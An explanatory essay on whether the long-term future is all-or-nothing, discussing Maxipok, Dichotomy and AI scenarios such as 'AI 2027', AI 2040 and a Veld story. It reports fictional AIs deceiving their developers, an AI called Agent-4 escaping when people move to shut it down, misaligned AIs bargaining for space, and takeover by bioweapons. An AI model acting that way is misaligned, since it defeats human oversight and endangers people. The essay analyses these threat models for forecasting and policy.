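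MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe's value is very strongly bimodal, whatever anyone does. Even if a forecast had two sharp peaks today, Dichotomy would be false if a campaign for better laws could move some futures from 60% of possible value to 80%.

Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can change the chance of catastrophe and if differences in value within each peak are small compared with the gap between the peaks. MacAskill and Assadi accept both assumptions and look for reasons to believe Dichotomy.

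### Would good societies converge?

Perhaps societies eventually achieve either nearly all of the possible value or almost none. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. If every civilisation that reached 1% of possible value went on to reach 90%, few futures would stay between those levels.

MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample is an immortal dictator without rivals. Such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it if doing so would change the ruler's aims. Competition wouldn't push this society in any particular direction either, since it has no competitors.

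A better argument for convergence starts from wealth. People's selfish wants tend to run out faster than their moral ones, because a tenth house adds less than the first, while saving a tenth life matters as much as saving the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = 1,000 × ln(x) + y

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. An extra unit of selfish spending adds 1,000/x, and an extra unit of moral spending always adds 1. With a budget below 1,000, this person spends everything on themselves. With a budget of a million, they spend 1,000 on themselves and the other 99.9% on moral aims. So if people become millions of times richer, even a faint wish to do good could determine how they use most of the universe.

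The difficulty is that y can stand for anything people never get enough of. Someone might want to collect galaxies or build endless temples to their god.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, looks at how much the very rich give away now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. But they reinvest most of their income, so philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they spend. These figures are too ambiguous to show whether wealth makes people more generous.

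MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people would agree on what is good, even after long reflection with superintelligent advisers. If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If none exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two people who think only happiness matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is the happiest. People today agree that health and wealth are good largely because both are useful for almost any purpose.

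One reader of "Beyond Existential Risk" replied that people who want whatever is truly best, rather than some particular cause, should come to agree as they pool their evidence. The theorems behind this reply assume that everyone has the same prior probabilities, which is a strong assumption in ethics. The reply also doesn't apply to people who don't want whatever is best. Some convergence seems quite possible, but Dichotomy requires nearly every surviving society to converge.

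### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Nearly all surviving futures would also be close in value if there were a fairly low limit on how good a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, with peace, freedom, scientific progress and an unspoiled Earth. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that the utopia has a large part of the value any future could have.

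A function that levels off can represent this. Let

V = tanh(W)

where W is total wellbeing and tanh is a curve that climbs almost straight from 0 and then flattens just below 1. If the common-sense utopia has W = 2, its value is 0.96. A future with a billion times as much wellbeing has a value of almost exactly 1, so it is only about 4% better.

The ceiling on the future's value has to be low enough for most futures in which humanity survives to get near it, but high enough that humanity isn't near it already, or there would be little left to gain from survival.

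Whose wellbeing counts towards W also matters. If the total includes everyone in the universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change W only slightly. A curve is almost a straight line over a small change, so in practice twice as many happy people would again be about twice as good. Including everyone would also make what people should do today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their wellbeing affects how close the total is to the ceiling. Counting only the difference that humanity makes avoids this but creates its own technical problems.

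Suffering is a more serious problem for this defence. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad, even though ten times as many people in utopia may not seem ten times as good. If badness has no limit, terrible futures can differ enormously in value, and making one less terrible could be worth more than preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi add that if one star system's worth of happiness is already close to the maximum possible value, a future that filled all 10²² reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would make human survival bad on average, the opposite of what defenders of Maxipok want to show.

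The reader who expected people to agree on what is best also doubted that many people would ever live lives worse than death, because people could choose to die. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. But farm animals can't choose to end their lives, and digital minds that somebody owns might not be able to either.

The argument still fails if badness is limited too. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view that scores happiness and suffering separately, with the same limit for each, and then subtracts the suffering score from the happiness score. Suppose one star system is enough to get more than halfway to either limit. A civilisation around 10²² stars could have flourishing lives around all but one of them, and suffering around that one star would still reduce its total value by more than half of the maximum possible.

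If the view instead subtracts suffering from happiness before applying the limit, it has a different odd implication. A future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out is worth nothing, but adding one happy star system makes it a near-utopia. A low limit applied this way would make most surviving futures nearly equal in value, which supports something like Dichotomy, but it would also imply that a million galaxies of suffering hardly matter.

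### Are the best uses of resources vastly better?

Even if value has no ceiling, the future could be all or nothing if one use of matter and energy were far better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, a future without it has almost none of the possible value, however pleasant it seems to the people living in it.

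MacAskill and Assadi argue that whether the future's value is all or nothing depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the uses people are likely to choose. For the all-or-nothing view to hold, they say, likely uses short of the best must average less than a thousandth of the value of near-best ones. Even if nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, that doesn't establish the view, because nearly every arrangement also fails to be a car and General Motors still makes cars.

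Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether a few experiences are far stronger than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and some research finds a similar pattern for pleasant feelings.

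MacAskill and Assadi also propose a test in which you choose between two ten-year periods. The first is as good throughout as the best experiences of your life. The second begins with three days of the best experience physically possible and is neutral after that. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you prefer the first, you implicitly think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had.

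But nobody has had the best possible experience, so people may be unable to judge what they would be giving up. Evolution also favored the capacity for extreme pain more than the capacity for extreme joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain as much in that time. Minds that evolution didn't shape might be capable of joys as intense as the worst human pain.

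MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse had been more confident that a few uses of resources would be much better than nearly all others. But they were asking when a future falls below half of the value possible, which takes only a two- or threefold difference. Dichotomy requires a thousandfold difference, which is much harder to support with evidence from human experience.

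### What if different groups divide the universe?

Even if valorium exists, some people might make it while others don't. If its makers control 30% of all resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. Anything that raised their share to 31% before people settled space would improve the future, even if it didn't prevent a catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines all three defences, and it is probably their strongest argument.

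The reader who expected moral agreement thought that division among enough groups could have the opposite effect. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise wastes them.

| Number of equal groups | Average share of possible value | Typical spread around the average | Shape of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 points | All or nothing |
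| 5 | 10% | 13 points | Spread over several intermediate values |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.3 points | One narrow peak at 10% |

If the future is divided among 10,000 groups, nearly every future in which we survive is worth about the same, so the main task might be to survive until the division. But the value of the future is all or nothing again if there is only one group, such as a world government.

The reader is right about the shape of the distribution, but Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the peaks. If better public debate raised each group's chance from 10% to 12%, the narrow peak would move to 12% and the future would be a fifth more valuable. The average may be hard to influence, as the reader expected. Groups that share a culture would also tend to make the same mistakes, so real outcomes would vary more than in the table.

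Groups that want different things could also trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy it can reach, both get nearly everything they want. Trade helps much less when each side wants to fill the universe with something different.

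It also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and use the other 99% perfectly. The future still achieves 98% of the possible value if suffering counts as much as happiness, but it is worse than nothing if suffering counts a hundred times as much (0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01).

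### Can uncertainty make the future less divided?

Nobody knows which of these theories of value is right. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smoother view will overall give some probability to futures of intermediate value, just as averaging two people's forecasts can fill a gap between peaks. This is MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument against Dichotomy.

They recognize that thinking Dichotomy is probably false isn't enough reason to ignore it. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance to a theory on which the best future is worth 1,000, and a 90% chance to a theory on which it is worth 1. The first theory contributes 100 to the expected value of the best future and the second only 0.9. If the first theory is all-or-nothing, this person should act almost as if Dichotomy were true, even though they think it probably isn't.

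But comparing the figures 1,000 and 1 requires a common unit, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare value between moral theories. If the best future is given the same value under every theory, the theory with extreme stakes gets no extra weight. If some familiar difference is given the same value instead, such as whether somebody stubs a toe today, that theory gets a great deal of extra weight.

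MacAskill and Assadi add that the second kind of method has no natural stopping point, because there could always be another theory with stakes a hundred times higher. If each theory is a tenth as likely as the one before, it contributes ten times as much to the total, which grows without limit. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show that the stakes are equal. Uncertainty is therefore a weaker objection to Dichotomy than the division of resources, which doesn't depend on comparing theories.

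### How good is a future without catastrophe?

MacAskill approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best it could realistically achieve. These factors play the same roles as P and K.

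His own estimates are about 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best achievable value. Raising Flourishing to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much, though this ratio varies greatly with the estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
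| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The low figures for Flourishing come mainly from "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "eutopia" to mean a future with at least 90% of the best achievable value. They argue that a rich, free and peaceful society could still lose most of the achievable value through one mistake, and its people might never notice anything wrong. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. It might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too, or devote its resources to friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters.

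Their simple model gives the future several independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile has the same structure. With five scores, each score averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has about 0.48. Only about 1.6% of futures reach half of that 0.48.

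So most futures in which humanity survives can be poor compared with the best, even if they would be wonderful compared with today. But the distribution of value in this model has only one peak, near zero, and a long thin tail towards the highest values. People can also do plenty to improve the future besides avoiding catastrophe, since raising any one score from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the future's value.

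The model awkwardly supports centralising power. If one decision-maker determined all five scores, so that they were always equal, the average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, because a high score on one would mean a high score on all. MacAskill finds this argument intriguing, but thinks it should be treated with great care because centralised power has a terrible record.

Even by a strict standard, people might aim for a narrow target and hit it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill estimated Flourishing at less than 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of arguments about moral convergence and trade, then revised it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

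He also argues that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Someone who has prevented a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run world. The expected Flourishing of the future they saved is therefore 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

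The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, which nobody has, so it doesn't show that people should work on Flourishing first. If a year's work could remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe but only 0.01% of the shortfall in Flourishing, working on catastrophe would do nearly three times as much good. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

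The comparison also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. MacAskill counts a future as nearly worthless if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a future with 1% of the best achievable value counts as survival. But losing 99% of humanity's potential could easily be "drastic" in Bostrom's sense. Suppose one surviving future in ten is near-best and the other nine achieve about 1% each. Flourishing is then a little over 10%. Someone who called those nine futures existential catastrophes would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 8% instead of 80%, and would conclude that almost all the possible gains come from raising that chance. They could want the same work done as MacAskill but would call it reducing existential risk.

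### Can a rule of thumb be false?

A reader who had once accepted Maxipok objected that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted something stronger than the original. A rule of thumb can't be true or false, only more or less useful than other rules. Bostrom did call Maxipok "not a principle of absolute validity" and recommended it as an aid to setting priorities. The version in *Beyond Existential Risk* is a claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at preventing catastrophe.

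By this standard, the world government is just one case where the rule gives bad advice, as every rule of thumb sometimes does. The reader wanted evidence that people who followed a different rule would do better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest avoiding harmful lock-in, improving any lock-in that does happen, and giving priority to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They don't show that people could recognise such events in advance, or that following these suggestions would work better than following Maxipok.

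But Bostrom wrote in an earlier paper that for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". Anyone who used Maxipok that way would consider work on the legal status of digital minds only if it also affected the risk of catastrophe. The objection defends the modest version of the rule, but not this use of it.

The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that could permanently make the future worse would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. This version allows for exceptions, such as a universe that good and indifferent groups share equally. It fits well with "No Easy Eutopia", in which a single mistake can remove most of the future's value. It would also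 make Maxipok a reasonable guide to many decisions, though people who used it would have to consider property law in space as well as extinction.

Another reader defended Maxipok on practical grounds. China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. A group that tried to improve the future without such an agreement might impose its own ideas on everyone else.

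MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people can still steer towards the best futures once they have worked out what those are. Governments could use temporary measures, such as treaties that expire, and wouldn't have to agree on a final goal. But they would have to agree to leave important questions open, and a government that expected to win the race for AI might prefer to settle those questions itself.

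## Do intermediate outcomes now get too little weight or too much?

People disagree about how much weight intermediate outcomes deserve partly because they have different dates in mind. Some expect any intermediate period to be short. Others think a mixed world could last for centuries or become permanent, and that people who have prepared only for utopia or extinction will be unprepared for it.

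### Why superintelligence might leave no middle

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the best-known recent case against stable intermediate outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently intelligent AIs to develop lasting goals that are only loosely related to what developers trained them for and that conflict with human survival. They think a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players.

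If people can't resist such a machine, they can share a world with it only if it needs them or cares about them. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject both hopes. They argue that humans are almost never the most efficient way to solve a problem, so the machine would have better options than paying people. They also think an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

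In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes some people's hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, and says Arnault would refuse.

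The comparison with Arnault shows that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it away. But Arnault has to refuse strangers partly because millions of them could ask, while a superintelligence near the Sun would have only one inhabited planet to spare. Rich people also pay for many things they care about only slightly. So the argument depends on whether a superintelligence would care about humans at all, which was also the main disagreement over Greenblatt's estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill.

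The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds the book strongest where it describes what an AI that surpasses every human could do. The claim is that if somebody builds such an AI, and it carries out long-term plans and doesn't specifically want people to live well, humanity is finished. That leaves open how long people might go without building one, and whether it would want people to live well.

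In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) give two less dramatic reasons to doubt that an intermediate outcome could last. They argue that human decisions would slow down an otherwise automated economy, so a society that kept people in charge would always be giving up large gains, and sooner or later somebody would try to take them. They also doubt that several AIs could balance one another for long. Software is easy to copy, so a small difference in ability could grow as the better system gained computing power and improved itself, until it dominated the rest. Hanson would object that rivals can copy good methods too.

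Many of the best-known intermediate stories also end badly. Critch's production web uses up the oxygen, and Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible end to gradual disempowerment. Anyone who cites these stories as evidence for an intermediate future is ignoring how they end.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely read version of the two-ending story. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

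In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and then finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues because China is close behind. The AI spreads through the government and the army, builds factories, and in 2030 kills everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read and uses them to build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

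Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and arrived at the race ending. They then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, but they didn't set out to show that only these two endings were possible.

The hopeful branch is also less utopian than it seems. The committee happens to use its power largely for the good of the world, but nobody could have stopped it from doing otherwise. AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* summarised the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". A permanent oligarchy whose subjects live well is an intermediate outcome, so "AI 2027" has one extreme ending and one that could turn out almost anywhere on the scale.

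In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the scenario's race ending. He pointed out that the story's technology is far beyond today's, but only the attacker benefits from it. A civilisation that can design a dozen quietly spreading diseases should also be much better at detecting and treating them. He therefore thought that an attempt to kill everyone with biological weapons would be far from certain to succeed.

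This is a good objection if people have defences that the hostile AI doesn't control. In the race ending, however, governments have already handed most of their important work to that AI, and better medicine won't protect people if it runs the hospitals.

### A sequel that ends in the middle

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story by Steven Veld published that January, gives people an AI of their own. Veld's two main changes to the assumptions are that OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and that its misaligned AI, Agent-4, tries to escape when people move to shut it down.

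Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. It later releases itself on the internet, and over a dozen countries start using it because they fear American dominance. Meanwhile one of OpenBrain's rivals has built Elara-3, an AI that does serve its makers. By December 2027 the two misaligned AIs control many weapons but see only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of space. Elara-3 and the White House accept. Humanity settles the remaining quarter, "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential".

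The misaligned AIs have an obvious reason to prefer this deal. If they value space in proportion to how much of it they get, a 10% chance of getting all of it is worth the same to them as a certain 10%, and the deal guarantees them 75%. The humans' reason for accepting is less obvious. If the humans kept all of space whenever a takeover failed, fighting would give them 90% on average, not counting the deaths. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. Even so, the settlement is very generous to the AIs, who are the weaker side.

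Kokotajlo found the story's quick change from crisis to grand treaty a bit too optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often when his team asks people to act out such crises. He also admitted that the slowdown ending of "AI 2027" is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight.

Veld's story shows how a few assumptions can decide whether a scenario ends at an extreme. The story depends on at least one company succeeding at alignment, which Veld says he is more hopeful about than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Without Elara-3, there would be nobody in the story to bargain on humanity's behalf.

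The think tank CFG avoided the two-ending format. It wrote five scenarios with two endings each, based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. The ten endings aren't evidence that intermediate outcomes are likely, but they make readers less likely to assume that only two outcomes are possible.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four others published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people create an intermediate period on purpose. According to the announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and ensure that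 each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, describes the result in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put billions of them to work on alignment. Governments pay everyone a dividend, which grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This world is intermediate because nobody has settled the long-run outcome, but it would feel nothing like ordinary life.

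Alexander thinks people could maintain such a pause for decades but not for centuries. Treaties break down. The main American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The team also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using them could start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't check every university. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible every year the pause lasts.

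The pause could last much longer once people had AIs they could fully trust. In the plan, such AIs take control of nuclear weapons around 2040 and can prevent the treaty from collapsing. Alexander writes that if these AIs then wanted until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time. So even in this plan, the intermediate outcome becomes secure only after people have solved most of the alignment problem and permanently handed over some of their power.

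The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reach a similar conclusion in *AI Survival Stories*, which asks how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years. They describe four ways: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI's goals lead it to spare people, or people can always detect and disable dangerous systems. A ban could last for millennia only if the countries involved kept finding it in their interest to obey. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%.

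Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that stopping short of superintelligence is enough for humanity to survive. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might defeat humanity through numbers alone. However, the researchers define survival fairly broadly, to include a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Others would call that permanent disempowerment.

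The AI Futures Project wrote at length about a slow, intermediate world without coming to expect one. It presents its plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its members put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they expected powerful AI slightly sooner than before.

### How long could an intermediate world last?

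A simple model can show why the date matters so much. Suppose, using invented rates, that each year an intermediate world has a 3% chance of becoming permanently good and a 2% chance of becoming permanently bad. The chance that it is still intermediate after t years is 0.95^t, which is 60% after 10 years, 8% after 50 and under 1% after 100. Eventually, 60% of worlds become good and 40% become bad.

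With these rates, two people who agree completely about how the world works could still seem to disagree if one is talking about 2036 and the other about 2126. Both should say that an intermediate outcome is the most likely in 2036 but will almost certainly have ended by 2126.

Now add a 1% chance each year that the middle itself becomes permanent, for example because a comfortable oligarchy secures its power for good.

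| State of the world | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate and unsettled | 54% | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Permanently intermediate | 8% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Permanently good | 23% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Permanently bad | 15% | 32% | 33% | 33% |

Each final share is its rate divided by the total of the three rates, 6%. Lock-in hardly changes the forecast for the next decade, but it raises the final share of intermediate outcomes from zero to one in six. The weight someone gives intermediate outcomes in the very long run should therefore depend on how easy they think lock-in is, from none if they think it impossible to a good deal if they think it fairly easy.

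A world can also stay intermediate without a dictator or a constitution to keep it there. In the version without lock-in, both rates might halve every ten years as people get better at managing the dangers and the big opportunities become rarer. About 36% of worlds would then never leave the middle, although the chance of leaving in the first year is still 5%. People who call the middle unstable are assuming that the rates don't fall this quickly.

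The rates could also rise suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares would raise the 2% rate to near certainty for the year somebody builds a superintelligence. In their view, how long the intermediate period lasts depends almost entirely on how long people can delay building one.

Even a temporary intermediate state matters a great deal to people alive now. With the original rates, the world spends on average about 18 of the next 50 years in one. Laws about jobs, surveillance and elections would affect people for most of their careers, whatever happened afterwards.

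### Forecasts with the same p(doom)

People who think intermediate outcomes get too little weight often blame the habit of asking for one number. Growiec and Prettner show how much that number can hide. They describe the future as four steps, each with its own probability:

- p₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all valuable work better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the important decisions.
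- p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that its goals start out right but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them.

Disaster follows from a takeover by an AI whose goals are wrong immediately or become wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then choose values for the four steps that roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates of p(doom), but warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. The table shows what three of their examples imply for the rest of the forecast.

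| Growiec and Prettner's example | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Such AI never arrives | It arrives, but people stay in charge | It takes over and serves people well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

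In all three examples, the chance of doom is 15–20%. But the two columns where people neither lose control nor reach extreme abundance add up to 75% in the first, 70% in the second and only 20% in the third.

The three forecasts also differ in how good they are on average, and how much they differ depends on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich. Suppose, with invented figures, that people consume 10 times what they need to survive if the AI never arrives, 20 times if it arrives but people stay in charge, and 1,000 times if it takes over and serves them well. If wellbeing is the natural logarithm of that multiple, it rises without limit as consumption grows. With doom counted as zero wellbeing, the three forecasts average 2.3, 2.8 and 5.1, so the third is more than twice as good as the first.

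If wellbeing is instead 1 − 1/consumption, it can never exceed 1, and the averages are 0.75, 0.77 and 0.84. More than a third of the gap between the first and third comes from the lower risk of doom, and the rest from people being richer in the futures without doom. Growiec and Prettner prefer a limit like this because it fits most estimates of how people feel about risk. They find that, with such a limit, a planner who cared about everyone might rather do without the AI than accept the danger. A pretty good intermediate future is also nearly as valuable as extreme abundance when wellbeing is limited this way, which is the opposite of what Dichotomy, the all-or-nothing view of value, implies.

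Growiec and Prettner's scheme treats every future in which people stay in charge as free of existential risk from AI, so it would count even a permanent dictatorship with obedient machines as safe. They acknowledge that they leave out deliberate misuse, and say that the total risk is therefore higher.

### What sounds respectable and what is easy to picture

Moderate forecasts can seem more respectable than extreme ones, and this affects what people publish. "AI 2040" originally discussed how to divide the galaxies among the people of Earth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved this out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. Anyone who read only the main text would think the team's expectations were more ordinary than they are.

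People may also settle on an intermediate outcome as a compromise between experts who expect extinction and experts who expect utopia, though neither group has given them a reason to expect one.

Vivid stories have the opposite effect. "Everyone dies" is easy to understand and hard to forget, while Veld needed about 6,000 words to explain how humanity might end up with a quarter of space. Alexander complains that people can't even picture AI going well. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to work through events step by step because they distrust "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

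Intermediate outcomes are especially easy to underestimate because there are so many of them. If ten different intermediate futures each have a 5% chance, together they have a 50% chance, but each looks too improbable to plan for. Extinction is a single outcome, so its probability already includes every way it could happen.

Detailed scenarios help with this problem but create another. A story with twelve developments, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 28% chance of coming true, though the detail may make it more convincing. This applies to "AI 2027" and to every intermediate scenario. One remedy is to write more scenarios. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan for managing an intelligence explosion in as much depth as his team's, so the difficulties in those rival plans are hard to see. He wants a large set of competing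 scenarios, including both predictions and recommendations.

Planning for only two cases also causes practical problems. A developer who prepares only for a misaligned takeover may treat an obedient superintelligence as success. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group of people, or even one person, would then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly argues that people talk a lot about the dangers of having many powerful AIs and too little about the dangers of having one, such as permanently fixed values and institutions that stop improving. These concerns are a reason to examine the single-power case more carefully, but they don't show that a multipolar world would be stable.

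### A likely outcome may deserve little work

A less likely danger can deserve more work if few people are working on it, which may be partly why safety leaders at the 2026 summit asked for more work on human takeover. How bad the outcome would be also matters. The figures in this example are invented. The last column is the product of the other three and shows the gain in hundred-thousandths of the future's value.

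| Outcome | Probability | Share of value lost | Share of the risk that one more team removes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 100% | 0.01% | 2 |
| Permanent oligarchy | 5% | 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Muddling through | 50% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The new team would do the most good by working on oligarchy, the least likely of the three outcomes, because few people have worked on it and the easiest measures haven't been taken yet. It would do the least good by working on the most likely outcome. Someone who expects decades of muddling through may therefore reasonably spend their career trying to prevent extinction.

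Greenblatt (2025) makes the same distinction between plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody tries to prevent one. He nevertheless recommends putting most effort into two plans in between. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its AI safe. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from its employer. Plan A would be much safer, but people inside AI companies can improve Plans C and D without waiting for governments to agree.

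The AI Futures Project instead spent most of a year on a plan it considers unlikely. Both choices could be right, since a plan with a 10% chance of happening may be worth a year's work by six people if the work makes it even slightly more likely. The team has also worked on less ambitious measures. In August 2026 it proposed rules for the American companies alone, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the project's blog.

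People who are sure that intermediate outcomes can't last still have good reason to work on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would mean keeping the world in an intermediate state for as long as possible. In the model without lock-in, almost every world eventually leaves that state, but what people do before then determines where many of them end up. Halving the yearly chance of a bad ending from 2% to 1% raises the final share of good worlds from 60% to 75%.
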